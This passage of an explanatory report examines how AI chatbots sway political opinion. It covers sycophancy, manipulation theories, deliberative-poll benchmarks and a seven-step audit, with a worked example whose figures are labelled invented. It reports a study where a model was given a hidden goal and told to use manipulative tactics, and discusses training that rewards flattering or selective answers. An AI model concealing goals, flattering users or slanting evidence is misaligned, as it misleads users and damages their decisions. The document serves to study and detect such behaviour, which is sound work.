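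Studies disagree more sharply about whether sycophancy affects opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports the effects in its title from three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, while Frantzi and colleagues found no relation. This is partly because they measured different outcomes, and flattery that pushes each camp further toward its own side can leave the average opinion unchanged. Frantzi and colleagues also checked whether the relation depended on people's starting opinions and found nothing significant, but they had few conversations without sycophancy for comparison. The larger set of experiments is better evidence on this point. Naveed and Fain also found a hint of an effect, since opinions grew stronger in 28% of discussions with the ordinary model and 19% with the objective one.

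The word "sycophancy" also covers different kinds of behaviour. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that used it for accepting false claims, supporting users' political views, endorsing their conduct in personal conflicts, and failing to question how they describe a situation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That result is about personal advice, and a model could side with users about a quarrel between friends without siding with them about a voting system.

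For disputed questions, it helps to separate a model's lean from its accommodation. A lean favours the same side whoever is asking, and accommodation favours the side of the person who asks. A developer can measure both by running the same conversation with a supporter and an opponent and scoring the last reply from −3 (against the reform) to 3 (for it):

lean = (supporter's score + opponent's score)/2

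accommodation = (supporter's score − opponent's score)/2.

If the supporter's conversation ends at 1.5 and the opponent's at −0.5, the lean is 0.5 and the accommodation is 1. A lean would produce the shift toward one view of feminism, while the CITP audit measured a form of accommodation. The simulated debates contained both. Training can remove one without removing the other, because a model trained never to flatter anyone could still favour the same side in every conversation.

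### Repairing the conversation

Three of the replies in the drifting conversation need changes. The list of problems can stay, with one sentence added: "Those are the drawbacks you asked about, and supporters would point to the wider choice of candidates." The user then knows that the list covers only one side, and the chatbot hasn't forced an argument on her.

When she brings up her grandmother and the discarded votes, the chatbot could say: "I'm sorry she found it hard. Most voters who have used the system tell pollsters it was easy, but we can't tell from that how older voters managed. Her ballot counts for her highest-ranked candidate still in the race, and drops out only if all the candidates she ranked have lost. Some people still think that's unfair. Ranking more candidates makes it less likely to happen." This reply responds to the story without treating it as evidence about voters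 in general, corrects the factual mistake, and leaves the judgment about fairness to her.

It could reply to her last question: "If a quick, simple ballot matters most to you, that's a reason to vote no. If you'd like to back a minor candidate with less risk of helping the one you like least, that's a reason to vote yes. You've told me about the first. How much does the second matter to you?"

It makes more sense for the chatbot to bring up the other side again when the user is about to draw a conclusion, or when its last few replies have all favored the same side. Requiring one argument for each side in every reply would be simpler, but it would irritate a user who only wanted to know how to fill in the ballot, and it would create false balance on a settled question. If the chatbot remembers which city the user lives in, it can use figures from that city's elections office as examples, but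 it shouldn't use her past political comments to decide which drawbacks to stress.

The developer can then run the conversation again with a user who likes the reform and whose grandmother found the ballot easy. The chatbot should be just as cautious about generalizing from one grandmother's experience, and its advice at the end should give the same two reasons.

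## Testing whether an answer informs or manipulates

An answer can change readers' opinions by giving them good reasons or by misleading them, and the size of the change doesn't show which it did. An answer that corrects a serious mistake should have a large effect, while a slanted answer on a familiar subject may have almost none. Telling informative answers from manipulative ones requires some idea of what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

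Two of the answers about ranked-choice voting make good test cases. The lopsided answer is Draft A, which is true throughout but gives evidence only for the supporters' side. The selective rebuttal is the refutational answer with its "Yes" and its recommendation removed. Those cuts make it look balanced, but it still rebuts only the critics' arguments.

### Three accounts of manipulation

The philosopher Robert Noggle reviews rival definitions of manipulation in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026). On one popular view, manipulation is a form of trickery. A liar gives someone a false belief, while a manipulator may instead make them feel misplaced guilt or dwell on something that hardly matters to the choice. In Noggle's 1996 version of this view, the manipulator must be trying to cause such a mistake.

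The lopsided answer contains nothing false, but it could leave a reader thinking that opponents have no figures of their own. The answer is manipulative if the writer knew of such a figure and left it out to create that impression, but not if the writer had never heard of it. The same test applies to the selective rebuttal, which gives the impression that only the critics' arguments have weaknesses.

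This focus on intention is hard to apply to AI. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the one that sells the most. The winning page may use a manipulative design that nobody chose. A chatbot's training could similarly favour misleading answers even if nobody at the company wants to mislead people.

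A second view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case, if it worked. Neither test answer bypasses reason, since both give readers arguments to think about. But guilt trips don't completely bypass reason either, and most people call those manipulative. If the definition is widened to cover every non-rational influence, it would also count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

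Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition covers the lopsided answer, because a reader can't see what the writer left out. The selective rebuttal is less clear, since anyone who checks whose arguments get a reply can see the pattern. Klenk objects that people sometimes know someone is manipulating them, as when an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Klenk also worries that this definition lets companies leave the job of uncovering manipulation to users.

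*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rationally persuasive and manipulative AI output without relying on intention. Rationally persuasive output is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to do so by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making.

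By these definitions, the lopsided answer could be either. It gives relevant facts, but it also exploits readers' sensible shortcut of assuming that the side with more figures has more evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. They add that rational persuasion can do harm when information is missing. For example, someone might persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

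Klenk prefers a third view, that manipulation is indifference to people's reasons. Someone manipulates people if they aim at an effect and choose their method for some purpose other than showing people reasons. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which differs from lying because the speaker doesn't care whether what they say is true. The idea extends to software without intentions, because an auditor can ask what function a feature serves.

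On this view, the same text can be manipulative or innocent, depending on how the model came to produce it. If the model's sources had more figures for one side, the lopsided answer is careless but not aimed at an effect. A selective rebuttal is manipulative if training rewarded whatever users rated highly and such rebuttals survived because users liked them. An auditor therefore has to examine the training as well as the text.

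The indifference view has problems too. Few people choose an interview suit to reveal reasons for hiring them, so the suit also seems to count as manipulation under this view. And a sincere writer who tries to explain both sides but does so badly doesn't count as manipulating anyone, even if readers are misled.

Klenk also argues that a true belief can result from manipulation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Even if she had been, Othello could have complained about how he came to believe it. So even if readers' beliefs are accurate, the answer may have manipulated them.

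An auditor can test an answer without settling the dispute over how to define manipulation. The encyclopedia entry cites the philosopher Anne Barnhill's suggestion that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether it is a problem matters more than agreeing on a definition. For AI answers, the likely features are false claims, missing evidence, uneven replies and training that rewards answers for their effect on users, and a developer can check for each.

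### Manipulative wording and changed minds

Manipulative wording is a poor guide to how an answer affects readers, although checking the text alone would take less work than testing them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one option.

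In the policy conversations, an AI judge checked replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. Yet the two models didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning other people was associated with more. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in nearly all comparisons, so a test in one country may not apply elsewhere.

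Both versions of the model concealed a goal, so this result doesn't show that honest persuasion works as well as manipulation. None of the eight tactics involves selecting evidence, so the lopsided answer and the selective rebuttal would both pass this check.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

Another approach is to compare an answer's effect with that of a process people already regard as a fair way to change minds. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one such process, the deliberative poll, at Stanford University in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again. Organisers have held more than 150 of these polls in 50 countries.

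*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American polls from 2019 to 2023 to test the influence of AI models. The polls covered 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half of the topics were about how chatbots should behave, and the others included taxes, energy and ranked-choice voting. The study randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of them discussed the topic with the model, which had no instructions to persuade them. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

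For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively related, both for the proposals on American policy (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01), where p is the chance of finding a relation at least this strong if there were none. The relation also held within political parties. It was not significant in the travel group, but that group was only a third as large, and finding a significant relation in one group but not another doesn't directly test whether the relation differs between them.

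The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most questions about how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the conversations were. Users' ratings may therefore be a poor measure of a model's influence.

The AI conversations and the polls differed in what they did to disagreement.

| Change on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
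|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on American policy, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 (probably chance) |

The increase in spread was statistically significant on its own, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07). Some of the increase may come from answering the same questions twice. There is therefore stronger evidence that the AI conversations, unlike the polls, failed to bring people together than that they drove people apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain the contrast with the polls, since a chatbot may agree with users more than their political opponents would, but they didn't test this.

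The best argument for the standard is that people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinion should move. A supporter and an opponent of a carbon tax will disagree about how far an answer should shift readers toward it, but they might agree that balanced briefings, discussion with opponents and questions to experts are a fair way to find out. The standard assumes that people in deliberative polls change their opinions mainly because of new information and reflection.

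Its creators raise several objections to it. Somebody has to select the briefing materials, and no selection is free of bias. The idea of deliberation behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from Americans. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model might also have better information than the people in a poll did, so a difference from the poll results could count in the model's favor.

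In a later article, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that a different random sample of people might have changed their minds differently, and that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning sign and recommend combining the test with others.

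Arguments may be one-sided, which is a serious problem for the two test cases. If the poll moved people toward ranked-choice voting, Draft A would match that shift and Draft B, which gives the opponents the extra evidence, would not, even though both drafts are equally one-sided. DeliberationBench is better suited to finding a general slant across many topics than to judging a single answer.

### What people learn from chatbots

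An informative answer should leave readers knowing more. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 2,858 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four topics, and rated the statements again. In the main experiment, some did their research with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and others with a search engine.

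Researching a topic with either a chatbot or a search engine raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones, compared with topics people hadn't researched. Research widened the gap between the two by 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that by only 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbots could therefore be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective, so "as effectively" in the paper's title is a little stronger than the data support. Taylor and Richey found similar results in two American experiments, reported in *AI chatbots and political learning*. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

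In a second experiment, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and this made no detectable difference to what people believed. This seems to conflict with the finding that models become less accurate as they become more persuasive, probably because these users were researching facts and asking their own questions, not just listening to an argument. The models were also older and had no web search.

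The participants' political views also became more progressive, by about the same amount with chatbots as with search engines. The true statements may have favoured progressive policies, or both sources may have leaned progressive. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that people's political views can shift as they learn, so a shift alone isn't a sign of manipulation.

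Gains in knowledge don't prove that an answer informs rather than manipulates, because a reader can learn ten true facts that all favour one side. An audit has to test what readers know about both sides.

### An audit in seven steps

The cheapest checks come first, so that a developer can fix obvious faults before paying for participants.

1. Check accuracy. Verify each claim, and also what a reader would infer from it.
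2. Count the evidence for each side. A reply to an argument counts for the side it helps. If the totals differ, find out whether the research is just as uneven.
3. Swap the order. Show half of the readers the answer with the other side first. The difference between the two halves is the effect of position.
4. Ask supporters of each view whether the answer states it fairly, and compare the two approval rates.
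5. Test readers' knowledge of both sides. Ask for the best argument on each side and the best reply to it, along with factual questions that a slanted answer would lead people to get wrong.
6. Compare shifts by prior opinion. Compare supporters with supporters in a control group, and do the same for opponents and undecided readers.
7. Tell some readers how the answer was built, and see whether the effect survives.

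*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* gives a reason to tell readers how an answer was built. A chatbot arguing for a policy moved people 12.6 points on a 0–100 scale when they saw no label and 13.1 points when a prominent label described it as AI. Almost everyone who saw no label already knew it was AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points, so about half of the effect depended on people not knowing how the chatbot had been set up. EU law has required chatbot providers to use an AI label since August 2026, but the label can't replace telling people how the chatbot was set up.

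A fall in the effect doesn't prove manipulation, because a warning can also make people discount good arguments. For example, warnings about ChatGPT's political bias made people discount the case for economists' consensus views. The auditor should therefore also tell some readers of a fairer version how that version was built, and compare the two falls. An effect that survives disclosure doesn't rule out manipulation either, because a tactic can still work on people who know about it, as the smell of cookies may on someone viewing a house.

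### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a developer audits the selective rebuttal by comparing it with a repaired answer that also replies to the supporters' two points. One reply is that the winner's majority leaves out ballots that have dropped out of the count. The other is that voting for a minor candidate can still help elect the voter's least favourite, if the minor candidate becomes strong enough to eliminate a compromise candidate. A control group reads about composting. All the results below are invented. Movements are in points toward the reform on a 0–100 scale, compared with the control group.

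| Check | Selective rebuttal | Repaired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Claims that help supporters / opponents | 4 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| Movement with supporters' points first / opponents' first | 6.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
| Supporters / opponents who say it states their view fairly | 88% / 70% | 84% / 81% |
| Readers who know the winner may lack a majority of all voters (control group: 40%) | 45% | 72% |
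| Movement among supporters / undecided / opponents | 4 / 9 / 5 | 0 / 2 / 1 |
| Average movement before / after readers learn how it was built | 6 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

The selective rebuttal passes the accuracy check, but the count of claims gives the first sign of a problem. The fairness ratings differ by 18 percentage points. The knowledge question is the most useful because it shows what went wrong. Readers of the selective rebuttal know hardly more about the winner's majority than people who read about composting.

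All three opinion groups moved toward the reform, and undecided readers moved most. The same thing would happen if the evidence favoured the reform. The shift counts against the answer only because the repaired version, whose claims are equally accurate, had almost no effect. The selective rebuttal also lost two thirds of its effect when readers learned that it addressed only one side, while the repaired answer lost none.

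The developer now has good reason to use the repaired answer, whatever "manipulation" means. The seven steps don't show why the model wrote the selective rebuttal, so it is still unknown whether the rebuttal was manipulative in Klenk's sense. The developer could investigate by comparing the model's answers from before and after it trained on users' ratings. If selective rebuttals became more common, the ratings probably encouraged them.

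The developer also needs enough readers. The fall from 6 points to 2 is a difference of 4 points, or d = 0.16 if ratings have a standard deviation of 25. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size (80% power) at the usual significance threshold, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.16² ≈ 613 readers.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The example needs 3,065 people in five groups: a control group, and each of the two answers with and without the explanation of how it was built. If everyone also gives a rating beforehand, and the two ratings correlate at 0.8, about 221 people per group are enough, or 1,105 in total.

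Some comparisons need more readers. Testing whether one answer loses more of its effect than the other takes twice as many per group, and comparing supporters, opponents and undecided readers takes a full-sized sample of each. The developer should ignore the 1-point difference between the two orders, because reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 9,800 readers per order.

To report that an answer is harmless, a developer should decide before the test how large an effect would matter, then check whether the results rule out an effect that large. With about 500 people per group, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* ruled out an effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

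### How the formats compare

Points in the table below are on a 0–100 scale. The averages for two-sided messages come from human-written messages, so applying them to AI answers is an inference. The last column lists faults that mislead readers. On Klenk's account, a fault is manipulative only if it is there because it persuades readers.

| Format | Likely effect | Strength of evidence | Informative if | Manipulative if |
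|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided message | Moves readers toward its view, often by several points | Strong, including large AI experiments | The matter is settled, or the user asked for one side and the answer makes that clear | It passes for the whole picture |
| Non-refutational two-sided message | About 2.5 points less persuasive than a one-sided message | Good for the average, poor for any one answer | The objections are the ones critics would choose | A feeble objection replaces a strong one |
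| Refutational two-sided message | About 4 points more persuasive than a one-sided message | Good for the average, poor for any one answer | The replies correct real mistakes | Equally good replies to the other side are missing |
| Even list with no advocate | Probably little movement on an open question, more doubt on a settled one | Weak for opinions, good for false balance | People disagree about values, or the evidence is open | It makes a discredited claim look respectable |
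| List with more evidence for one side | Perhaps a few points toward that side | Inference only | The research is just as uneven, and the answer makes that clear | Comparable evidence for the other side is missing |
| List with a weight-of-evidence statement | Beliefs closer to the expert view | Fairly good for science articles | The statement matches what experts think | It exaggerates agreement or presents a value judgment as a finding |
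| List with replies to every side | Unknown | No direct tests | The replies are as strong as the evidence allows | One side gets only token replies |
| List with a conditional verdict | Unknown | No direct tests | The conditions cover the main values at stake | The conditions leave out a value that favours one option |
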